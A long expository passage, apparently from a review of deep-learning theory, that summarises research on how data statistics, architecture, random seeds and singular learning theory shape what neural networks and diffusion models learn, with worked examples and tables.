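The formula for eigenvalues uses only the covariance of the inputs, a second-order statistic, which involves at most two input numbers at a time. Photographs also have higher-order statistics, which describe how three or more pixels vary together. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that classifiers use low-order statistics first and higher-order ones only later.

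To test this, they trained copies of an image classifier, all with the same starting weights, on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and on three artificial substitutes. They then tested every copy on real photographs. The table shows for how long each substitute worked as well as the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Artificial training images | What they preserve | Training steps with the same test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
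| Random images from a Gaussian distribution for each class | each class's mean and covariance | about 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | also some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | higher-order statistics more accurately | about 2,000 |

The Gaussian images look like coloured noise, but for the first 50 steps, training on them improved the network's performance on real photographs as much as training on real photographs did. A vision transformer also learned in this order. So did a network that had already been trained on ImageNet, which makes it unlikely that random starting weights are the cause.

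Refinetti and colleagues explained the effect mathematically for a single artificial neuron, which separates two classes with a straight line. At first the line's direction depends only on the difference between the class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on fourth-order statistics. More of the data's structure therefore influences the line's direction as the neuron learns, even though the boundary is always a straight line.

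Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they edited images from one class as little as possible to make their means and covariances match those of another class. A network that relies on these statistics should assign the edited images to the other class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network did so for more than 40% of them, compared with 10% for random guessing. The means and covariances of the training data therefore correctly predicted a kind of mistake on out-of-distribution inputs.

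In another test, the researchers generated images that matched a class's low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks became good at classifying these images early in training and then lost the ability, often ending up worse than chance. How a network classifies these images therefore depends on how long it has trained, even though the training distribution stays the same. The decline was small for handwritten digits, probably because matching the mean and covariance is enough to produce recognisable digits.

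For text, the statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences, which Belrose and colleagues prove are equivalent to the statistical moments used for images. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on random text generated from either token frequencies or pair frequencies. The models' loss on this text reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, earlier for single tokens than for pairs. The loss then rose, as it had for images, but fell again after about step 1,000. By then, the largest model predicted later tokens in a sequence better than earlier ones, which suggests that it was estimating the random text's statistics from the preceding tokens.

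Later work found similar results in transformers. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) reports the same bias. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, cites Chang and Bergen's finding that a small part of language models predicts each token from the previous one and forms early in training. The paper also suggests another explanation for all these results. Networks may learn the most common patterns first, and in natural data these may happen to be the patterns that low-order statistics capture. Telling the two explanations apart would require data in which complicated patterns are the common ones.

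### The shape of internal representations

Statistics of text can also predict how a model arranges related words internally. Word-embedding models such as word2vec, which came before modern language models, give each word a vector (a list of numbers) and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. The quantity

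$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)}$$

is positive if the words occur together more often than chance, and negative if less often. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result that such models learn the leading eigenvectors of $M$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. One can therefore calculate the word vectors from the counts without training a model.

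For example, suppose that $M$ is 1 for each season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. The eigenvalues are 1.6 (twice), 0.8 and 0. The eigenvector for 0.8 has the same value for every season, so it doesn't separate them. The two eigenvectors for 1.6 put spring at (0.89, 0), summer at (0, 0.89), autumn at (−0.89, 0) and winter at (0, −0.89). The seasons form a square in calendar order because $M$ depends only on how far apart two seasons are in the yearly cycle.

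For the twelve months, the same reasoning predicts a circle, which other researchers had already found inside large language models. Years don't repeat, so Karkada and colleagues predict an open curve for them, with smaller ripples in further dimensions. For places, they predict something like a map. These predictions agreed well with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the internal activations of a large language model, though only qualitatively for the US states, which are unevenly spaced.

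When the researchers removed all counts of two months occurring together, 1,000-dimensional vectors still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. They attribute this to other words, many of which are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the months get their positions from the rest of the vocabulary. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding number words was not. This makes it hard to trace such a structure to particular training examples, because the most obvious candidates, sentences that mention two months together, are not needed.

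The proofs cover only word-embedding models, in which each word has one fixed vector. A language model adjusts a word's representation to its context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb, and the circle becomes clearer in later layers if the prompt shows that "May" is the month. The theory doesn't explain this adjustment or how the model uses the circle. It also didn't cover hierarchies of concepts, such as kinds of animal, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) has since traced those to the same kind of statistics.

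Another prediction starts from the process that generates the data. For example, a source might have two hidden states, A and B. In state A it produces the letter "a" 80% of the time and "b" otherwise. In state B it produces "a" only 20% of the time. After each letter, it stays in the same state 90% of the time. An observer who starts with no idea of the state can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the source will be in state A for the next letter. After one "a", this probability is 74%. A second "a" raises it to 84%, while a "b" instead lowers it to 43%. Such probabilities are called belief states, and an observer has to keep track of them to predict the source as well as possible.

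With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the source determines which points can occur. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from sources like this and used a linear map to recover the predicted arrangement of points from the activations. In one case the arrangement was an intricate fractal. They made the prediction without looking at the network, but they needed to know the exact process that generates the data, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

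### Would a theory of data be enough?

The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that explaining why networks generalise requires describing the structure of the world their data come from. They focus mainly on image classification. Classical statistical learning theory gives upper bounds on a model's error that hold for every possible source of data, but for networks flexible enough to fit anything, these bounds are too loose to be informative. Photographs are a very unusual source of data, because neighbouring pixels tend to be equally bright except at the edges of objects, similar patterns recur at every scale, and few pictures are halfway between a cat and a dog.

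One of their arguments uses random labels. A large network can memorise photographs with random labels but then fails on new photographs, while the same network generalises well if the labels are correct. The network's flexibility and its bias towards certain functions are the same in both cases, so Batterman and Woodward attribute the difference to the data. The photographs can also be the same, so the structure that matters here must be in the relation between images and labels.

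Batterman and Woodward also discuss the objection that any helpful feature of the data could be redescribed as a restriction on the functions a network tends to learn. For instance, networks might be said to generalise because they tend to learn smooth functions. Batterman and Woodward answer that this tendency helps only if the data are suitably smooth. Tabular data often aren't, and neural networks tend to do worse on them than methods based on decision trees. More generally, they reject the idea that some ranking of hypotheses by simplicity is right for all data.

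The comparison with decision trees also shows that data alone can't explain success or failure, since the two methods learn from the same tables. Batterman and Woodward argue that the structure of the data is a necessary part of the explanation, which is compatible with the network's own inductive biases being another part.

Simon and colleagues argue that researchers need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a model with adjustable parameters learns it. They reject the stronger claim that a theory of data would make a theory of deep learning unnecessary. They agree that data matter, because no learning method can generalise from completely arbitrary data. They also cite evidence that networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations, a similarity that might ultimately come from structure shared by different data sets. However, how similar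 the representations appear depends on the measure used to compare them.

The successful calculations support the reply, because each includes facts about the learner, such as the hidden layer that makes a linear network learn the shared features of birds first, or the constants $c$ that come from the kernel. The parentheses task shows the need for such facts even more clearly. Equal-Count and Nested agree on every training string, so no statistic of the training distribution, of any order, can by itself show which rule a network will follow.

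Theorists also do not know which statistics of natural data they would need to calculate what a network learns. Simon and colleagues ask whether these statistics differ between models and stages of training, as the experiments with artificial images suggest. They propose scaling laws as a decisive test. The test loss of large networks falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters and the computing power used in training, and many researchers believe that structure in the data largely determines the exponents. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict these exponents in realistic settings, and the exponents may also depend on the architecture and training method.

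## Can a model's outputs be predicted from its training set without its weights?

Diffusion models, which generate images, allow a stricter test of data-side theories than predicting test error or the order of learning. Researchers can give a theory's formula and a trained network the same random noise and check whether both produce the same image. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* cites earlier findings that models with different architectures tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data, which gave some reason to expect a match.

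During training, a program adds noise to training images and the network learns to recover the clean image. If $x$ is the clean image, the noisy one is $y = x + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ contains a random number for every pixel and $\sigma$ is the noise level. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise at a high $\sigma$. At each step the network computes a guess $D(y)$ at the clean image, and the program replaces $y$ with

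$$y' = D(y) + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,\big(y - D(y)\big)$$

where $\sigma'$ is the next, lower noise level. This keeps the guess and shrinks whatever the network took to be noise. Some versions add fresh noise at every step, but in this one the starting noise and the network fully determine the picture.

### The ideal denoiser

The training loss is the squared difference between the guess and the clean image. The guess with the lowest expected loss is an average of all the training images $x_i$, each weighted by the probability that it is the one behind the noise:

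$$D(y) = \sum_i w_i(y)\,x_i, \qquad w_i(y) = \frac{e^{-\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert y - x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

This ideal denoiser is a dual form with no trained weights. It averages the training images, and those most similar to the noisy image, pixel by pixel, count the most.

However, it can only reproduce training images. Suppose the squared distances from $y$ to two training images are 10 and 12. At $\sigma = 3$ their weights are 0.53 and 0.47, so the guess is a blend. At $\sigma = 1$ the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and at $\sigma = 0.3$ the nearer image has more than 99.99% of the weight. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that moving towards a training image raises that image's weight, which strengthens the pull towards it. With real images, one image dominates early in generation because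 the training images lie so far apart, and preventing this would take an amount of data exponential in the number of pixels.

Trained networks sometimes reproduce training images but usually generate new ones, so they can't have learned the ideal denoiser, even though it is the exact solution to their training problem. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show the difference in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* by adding a little noise to images from outside the training set. The network's output keeps the coarse structure of the image, while the ideal denoiser replaces it with the nearest training image. A theory therefore has to explain how networks differ from the ideal denoiser and why they still produce sensible pictures.

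### Patches instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation relies on two properties of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding the same small filters across it. The first is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of input pixels around it. The second is equivariance, which means that the network treats every position in the same way, so shifting the input shifts the output. These inductive biases stop the network from learning the ideal denoiser.

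They then worked out the best possible denoiser under these restrictions. Its guess for pixel $j$ is

$$D_j(y) = \sum_p w_p\, p_0, \qquad w_p \propto e^{-\lVert y_{\Omega_j} - p\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $y_{\Omega_j}$ is the patch of the noisy image around pixel $j$, $p$ runs over every patch of that size at any position in any training image, and $p_0$ is the value of $p$'s central pixel. The formula has the same form as the ideal denoiser, but each pixel has its own set of weights, so distant parts of the image can move towards different training images.

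The simplest case is a training set of two images, one all black (−1 at every pixel) and one all white (+1). With $N$ pixels, the ideal denoiser's guess is the same for every pixel, $\tanh\big(\sum_j y_j/\sigma^2\big)$, so the sign of the sum determines the colour of the whole picture. If each patch is a single pixel, the guess for pixel $j$ is $\tanh(y_j/\sigma^2)$, which depends only on that pixel. For example, if four pixels start with noise in the proportions 1.2, −0.4, 0.3 and −1.5, the sum is negative, so the ideal denoiser makes all four black. The single-pixel formula makes them white, black, white and black. It can produce any of $2^N$ images, which is 16 here and more than $10^{300}$ for an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

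Larger patches make the generated images somewhat more orderly. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if generation converges, each pixel of the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch most similar to the patch around it. In the black-and-white case with patches of 3 by 3 pixels, every pixel must therefore have the majority colour of its patch. Stripes meet this condition if they are two pixels wide but not if they are one pixel wide. With real photographs, the result is what they call a patch mosaic, in which neighbouring patches must agree but distant ones need not.

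Without locality, the best equivariant denoiser can only generate shifted copies of training images. Most convolutional networks aren't perfectly equivariant, because they surround the image with zeros, which reveal where the edges are. Kamb and Ganguli adjust the formula for this by comparing patches near an edge only with training patches at the same distance from that edge.

### Comparing the formula with trained networks

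They tested the adjusted formula on two convolutional designs without attention. The ResNet was a plain stack of eight layers, in which an output pixel can depend on at most 17 by 17 input pixels. The U-Net shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, so an output pixel can depend on the whole image. For each data set they generated 100 pictures with the network and 100 with the formula, from the same starting noise, and measured how closely the pixels agreed using $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the medians. FashionMNIST consists of pictures of clothing, MNIST of handwritten digits and CelebA of faces.

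| Images | ResNet, patch formula | ResNet, ideal denoiser | U-Net, patch formula | U-Net, ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The formula predicts individual pictures, most of them unlike anything in the training set, without using the networks' weights. It even reproduces the networks' mistakes. The networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the formula did too when it started from the same noise. Late in generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

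However, the formula needs a patch size, which has to be found using the trained network. Kamb and Ganguli found that this size shrinks during generation, ending at 3 by 3 pixels, but they had no way to calculate it in advance. At each noise level, they tried a range of sizes and kept the one that brought the formula's guesses closest to the network's. This adds only one number per step, far too little information to encode the pictures, but it means the prediction isn't made from the training set alone.

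Faces were an exception to equivariance. The U-Net trained on CelebA agreed better (0.90) with a version of the formula that compares each patch only with training patches from the same position. Eyes and mouths are nearly always in the same place in these photographs, and the U-Net's output for a pixel can depend on the pixel's position because it can depend on the whole image. The ResNet's output for pixels near the centre can't depend on their position, and its faces were less well formed.

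*An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) extends the approach to networks that fill in missing parts of an image or undo blurring, and reports that a similar local formula closely matches their outputs. Neogi and Iqbal (2026) point out in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* that the formula is conceptually simple but requires a sum over every patch in the training data. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 51 million patches. Neogi and Iqbal look for a description with only a few parameters, which would be closer to what most people mean by an explanation.

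### Networks with attention

Many diffusion models also contain attention layers, which let any part of the image affect any other. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with an existing U-Net that had attention layers and was trained on CIFAR-10. They reused the patch sizes they had measured on the ResNet. The formula's median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In the largest group of pictures, the network's output resembled the formula's mosaic but contained a recognisable object where the mosaic had only a suggestion of one.

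Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, found that how well local formulas predict a network's pictures depends on how long the network has trained. Early in training, the formulas predicted the pictures produced by both attention U-Nets and diffusion transformers, which have no convolutional backbone, with a median $r^2$ of about 0.85 to 0.93. Agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined. So these networks behave locally at first, even though a transformer's attention layers don't require it, and later learn something the formulas leave out.

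They also trained pairs of networks on two sets of images with no image in common. Given the same noise, the two networks produced nearly identical pictures, and so did the formula when they computed it from each set. This complicates tracing a picture to its sources, because the formula expresses each pixel as a sum over particular training patches, yet an entirely different collection of patches gives almost the same result. These pictures depend on the statistical properties that the two sets share.

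### Does locality come from the data?

Because transformers also behave locally, Lukoianov and colleagues argue that convolution can't be the main reason for locality. They trace it to correlations between pixels. Their starting point is the Wiener filter, the best denoiser among those that are linear in the noisy image. Let $U$ contain the main directions in which the training images vary, and let $\lambda_i^2$ be the variance along each. For images with a mean of zero, the filter multiplies $y$ by

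$$W = U\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2+\sigma^2}\right)U^\top$$

Directions in which the images vary much more than the noise pass through almost unchanged, and the rest shrink towards zero.

A case with two pixels shows how this produces locality. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, as for neighbours in a photograph. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, the filter estimates the first pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. At $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the multipliers are 0.95 and 0.04, because the pixel's own value is now reliable enough to use almost alone. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's multiplier would be zero at any noise level. In natural photographs, correlation fades with distance, so the filter relies on a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this pattern.

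Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each input pixel affected a given output pixel in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the patterns of influence were similar in a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, and both were close to the Wiener filter's. On centred photographs of faces, the patterns were no longer local. They followed correlations across the face, such as those between the two eyes, and differed from one output pixel to another.

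Their best evidence comes from changing the data. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net. The pixels along the letter now varied together, so each helped predict the others. At noise levels low enough for the letter to show through, the network's pattern of sensitivity took the shape of a W. The architecture was unchanged, so the change in the data must have caused the new pattern.

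They also used the covariance for prediction. They kept the ideal denoiser's weighted average but, for each pixel, compared images only at the positions that count in the Wiener filter. This requires no measurements on a trained network, although they had to choose a cut-off for which positions count, and used a different one for MNIST. The table gives the average $r^2$ between each method's pictures and those of a trained U-Net without attention. Negative values mean a prediction is worse than a constant one.

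| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula does much worse here than in their own tests, but the networks and procedures differed, so the scores aren't comparable. The last row is more informative, because it shows that a second U-Net that started from different random weights agreed with the first far better than any formula did, especially on MNIST. Most of what the formulas miss is therefore something that networks of this design reliably learn from these images across training runs.

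The derivation also assumes more about the learner than the paper's title suggests. The Wiener filter is the best denoiser only among linear ones. Among all denoisers, the best for the same images is the ideal one, which copies them. Lukoianov and colleagues get linearity by assuming that a network's sensitivity is the same for every input, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. If the learner is roughly linear, the data determine the shape of the patches, but its linearity has to come from something other than the data.

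Hunt and colleagues offer another reason why patches shrink as noise falls. A local formula starts copying when a noisy patch contains enough information to identify the training image it came from. Identifying one of 1,000 images takes about 10 bits. At high noise levels, each pixel provides information in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, so a patch $L$ pixels wide provides it in proportion to $L^2/\sigma^2$. The widest patch that avoids copying therefore grows as $\sigma\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. Going from 1,000 images to 50,000 widens it by only about 25%. For natural images, this limit is close to the width of the Wiener filter at every noise level, so a match in patch size can't show whether a network is following correlations or staying just short of memorisation.

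### The same images, different architectures

If the training data alone determined a model's outputs, changing the architecture should make little difference. Levine and Weiss tested this in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (May 2026) by training several U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA photographs and generating pictures from the same noise. They varied the number of pooling layers (which shrink the image, so each output pixel depends on a larger area), the number of channels (which limits how much the network can represent at each position) and how the networks handled image edges.

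| U-Net | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Standard, with 3 pooling layers | fairly realistic new faces |
| 4 pooling layers | mostly copies of training images |
| 2 pooling layers | badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | blurred faces |
| Opposite edges joined together | features without regard to position |

All five networks had access to the same statistics, so the statistics can't explain the differences. Lukoianov and colleagues' formula doesn't include the architecture, so it would give the same picture for all five. Levine and Weiss conclude that locality isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the last two networks have the same receptive field (the input area that can affect an output pixel) as the standard one.

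This objection is weaker against Kamb and Ganguli's theory than against one based on locality alone, because theirs also includes equivariance. They had already found that joining the edges of the image made generated digits look more like texture, both in the formula and in the network. Given the memorisation limit, one would also expect a network with a larger receptive field to copy when trained on only 1,000 images. The blurred faces are harder to explain, since neither locality nor equivariance depends on the number of channels.

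Networks without locality can also produce new images. Levine and Weiss trained fully connected networks, in which every output pixel can depend on every input pixel, and varied the width of the hidden layer. With 1,000 hidden units, as many as there were photographs, the network reproduced the training set, but with 500 or 100 it generated new, less detailed images. All these experiments used a very small data set, so the differences between architectures might be smaller with more images.

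For simpler denoisers, Levine and Weiss prove exactly which properties of the training data affect the output for a given architecture. A linear denoiser generates images from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, and no other property of the data affects it. They confirmed this by training one linear denoiser on CelebA and another on images generated by the first. The two produced nearly the same images from the same noise. A denoiser that is a polynomial of degree $d$ depends only on the first $2d$ moments of the data, meaning averages of products of up to $2d$ pixel values. A convolutional denoiser depends only on the distribution of patches in the data.

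It therefore makes little sense to assign one percentage of a picture to the data and another to the architecture. The architecture determines which statistics of the training images can affect the output, and the images determine their values. For a small convolutional network, Kamb and Ganguli could predict most of an individual picture from the architecture and the images, using the trained network only to set the patch sizes. For a fully trained network with attention, nobody has yet worked out which statistics affect the output.

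## What decides between solutions that fit the same data?

Two U-Nets that started from different random weights produced nearly the same pictures, so the data and the architecture mostly determined the result. Chance matters more in other tasks. In Li and colleagues' parentheses task, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, could change the rule that a network followed.

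### One hundred runs of the same training

In an early demonstration with ordinary text, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run used the same pretrained model and the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

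All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from the same source, and any two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails. A model that only checks whether the first sentence contains all the words of the second will wrongly conclude that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, where guessing would score 50%.

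Some errors occurred regardless of the seed. Nearly all the models classified "The student was stopped by the doctor" as implying "The student stopped the doctor", and none scored above 4% on passives like this. The same training can therefore produce one mistake in every run and another only with some seeds.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, so small random differences decide where a run ends. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that did relatively well on the shortcut test and those that failed it lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. This supports the idea of separate minima but doesn't show that they are equally attractive.

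### Which data make the seeds agree?

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied how the make-up of the training data affects this variation. They used a question-forming task like that of Li and colleagues, in which the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule both fit every training question. The models also had to copy statements. Copying doesn't show which verb to move in a question, so they could vary these statements freely. They trained models with 50 random seeds on each data set, and every model was perfect on in-distribution questions.

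The deciding factor was whether the copied statements were centre-embedded, meaning that a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". In right-branching statements, the extra clause comes at the end. The table shows how the models handled questions on which the two rules differ.

| Statements to copy | Behaviour on the new questions |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | strong preference for the main-clause rule |
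| 1% right-branching | main-clause rule much less likely |
| 99% right-branching | first-auxiliary rule in all runs |
| All right-branching | neither rule, about 25% accuracy (random guessing) |

Qin and colleagues explain that a model can predict right-branching sentences from nearby words, but to predict centre-embedded ones it must track which verb belongs to which noun. That requirement makes a tree-like analysis more efficient, and the model then applies the same analysis to questions.

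Surprisingly, removing the few sentences that favour the main-clause rule also stopped the models from learning the other rule (last row of the table). The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety. Models that saw fewer than five distinct sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements memorised those structures and did not learn a general rule. With 5 to 20 structures, accuracy on the new questions swung up and down during training, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. With at least 50, training reliably settled on a rule.

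Mixing the two kinds of statement also made training unstable. The runs that settled scored either 100% or 0% on the new questions, so an average over seeds would describe hardly any of the networks. In an unstable run, the rule the network appears to follow depends on when training stops. The models were small, with a vocabulary of 72 words, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to larger ones.

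### Simplicity as volume

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a quantitative account of which solutions the data favour. It describes Bayesian inference, in which the data make some weights more probable than others, and leaves out the steps of training. One begins with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over weights before seeing any data, such as the one used to choose random starting weights. Let $L_n(w)$ be the average loss on $n$ examples, where the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The distribution after seeing the data, called the posterior, is

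$$p(w) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}$$

The probability of a region of weights is the sum of this density over the region, so a region can be probable because its loss is low or because it contains a large volume of weights whose loss is almost as low.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measures how this volume shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a solution $w^*$ whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. For small $\epsilon$, and apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases,

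$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. Each halving of $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify weights that are good enough. A solution with a lower LLC is simpler in this sense.

For the bowl-shaped loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, $\lambda$ is 1, and halving $\epsilon$ halves the area. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is much flatter around zero, $\lambda$ is 1/4, and halving $\epsilon$ removes only 16% of the area. A bowl with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$, but neural networks usually have lower values because many settings of their weights compute the same function. For example, the network $f(x) = uvx$ has two weights whose product should be 1. Moving along the curve $uv = 1$ doesn't change the function. Only movement off the curve changes the loss, so $\lambda$ is 1/2, the same as for a bowl with one weight.

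### Accuracy against simplicity

The LLC also determines how probable a solution's neighbourhood is. Weights contribute much to this probability only if their loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum, because the factor $e^{-nL_n}$ is tiny for the rest. The volume of those weights is proportional to $(1/n)^\lambda$, so the neighbourhood's probability is roughly proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}\, n^{-\lambda}$. Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy:

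$$F \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Free energy is the sum of a penalty for errors, which grows in proportion to the number of examples, and a penalty for complexity, which grows much more slowly.

Suppose two solutions have equal loss and LLCs of 20 and 30. The simpler one then leads by $10 \log n$ in log probability (natural log), which makes it $n^{10}$ times as probable. With 1,000 examples, the odds are $10^{30}$ to one. Now suppose the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.001 per example.

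| Examples | Advantage from simplicity ($10\log n$) | Advantage from accuracy ($0.001n$) | More probable solution | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 1 | simple | about $10^{30}$ to 1 |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 10 | simple | about $10^{36}$ to 1 |
| 100,000 | 115.1 | 100 | simple | about 4 million to 1 |
| 117,000 | 116.7 | 117 | roughly equal | |
| 200,000 | 122.1 | 200 | complex | about $10^{34}$ to 1 |

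The complex solution overtakes the simpler one when $n/\log n$ reaches $10/0.001 = 10{,}000$, at about 117,000 examples. The formula omits terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$, and these could shift the crossing point in a real case.

Equal-Count and Nested both fit the parentheses data perfectly, so for large $n$ the difference in LLC should decide between them. The LLC depends on the data as well as the network, which is why Wang and Murfet could alter it by changing the training set. But the odds in the table are hard to reconcile with the variation between seeds, because if training reached solutions with these probabilities, even a modest difference in LLC would lead to the same rule in practically every run. Where different seeds lead to different rules, either the difference in LLC is very small or training does not follow these probabilities.

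### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights around the trained network and see how much the loss rises:

1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$ and continue with small gradient steps, adding random noise to each step and a pull back towards $w^*$. This procedure, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, visits nearby weights roughly in proportion to $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$, where $\beta = 1/\log n$.
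2. Record the loss at the weights it visits and take the average.
3. Calculate $\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss} - L_n(w^*)\big)$.

With 10,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 1,086. If the average loss of the sampled weights is 0.070 and the trained network's loss is 0.050, the estimated LLC is about 21.7. The method gives the correct value of 1/2 for a single weight with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, because the samples have variance $1/(n\beta)$ and therefore an average loss of $1/(2n\beta)$.

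The estimates matched the known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. For most other networks, nobody knows the true LLC, and the estimate depends on the strength of the pull towards $w^*$. Lau and colleagues therefore rely on comparing similar networks. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to lower estimated LLCs and higher test accuracy. Training loss could not have distinguished most of these networks, because it fell to about zero in most runs.

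### A simpler solution than the intended one

The free energy formula suggests that training can go wrong even if the data fully specify the intended behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider an AI system whose training data describe a set of human values with many exceptions and fine distinctions. Even if the behaviour its developers want is the only solution with the lowest loss, there may be a much simpler shortcut that complies in most training cases. In the example above, the shortcut would remain more probable than the intended behaviour until the developers had collected about 117,000 examples.

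The data contain cases on which the shortcut fails, so this differs from underspecification. But there are too few such cases to outweigh the shortcut's simplicity. If they were twice as common and the LLCs stayed the same, the difference in loss would double and the crossing point would fall to about 55,000 examples.

To apply this to training, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that more training steps shift a network between solutions much as more data shifts the posterior. A network might then spend part of its training at the simple solution, and might still be there when training stops. Their main evidence is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues with transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC and later moved to a memorising one with a higher estimated LLC.

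That is the predicted order, but in this experiment the simple solution was the one that generalised. A preference for simplicity is harmful only if the unintended behaviour is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this is plausible for human values, but one can't tell from the theory itself which behaviours are simple. They also point out that developers often compress finished models to run them on phones or robots, which again trades accuracy for lower complexity.

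### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

Everything said so far about training assumes that gradient descent tends to find solutions that are probable under the posterior. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

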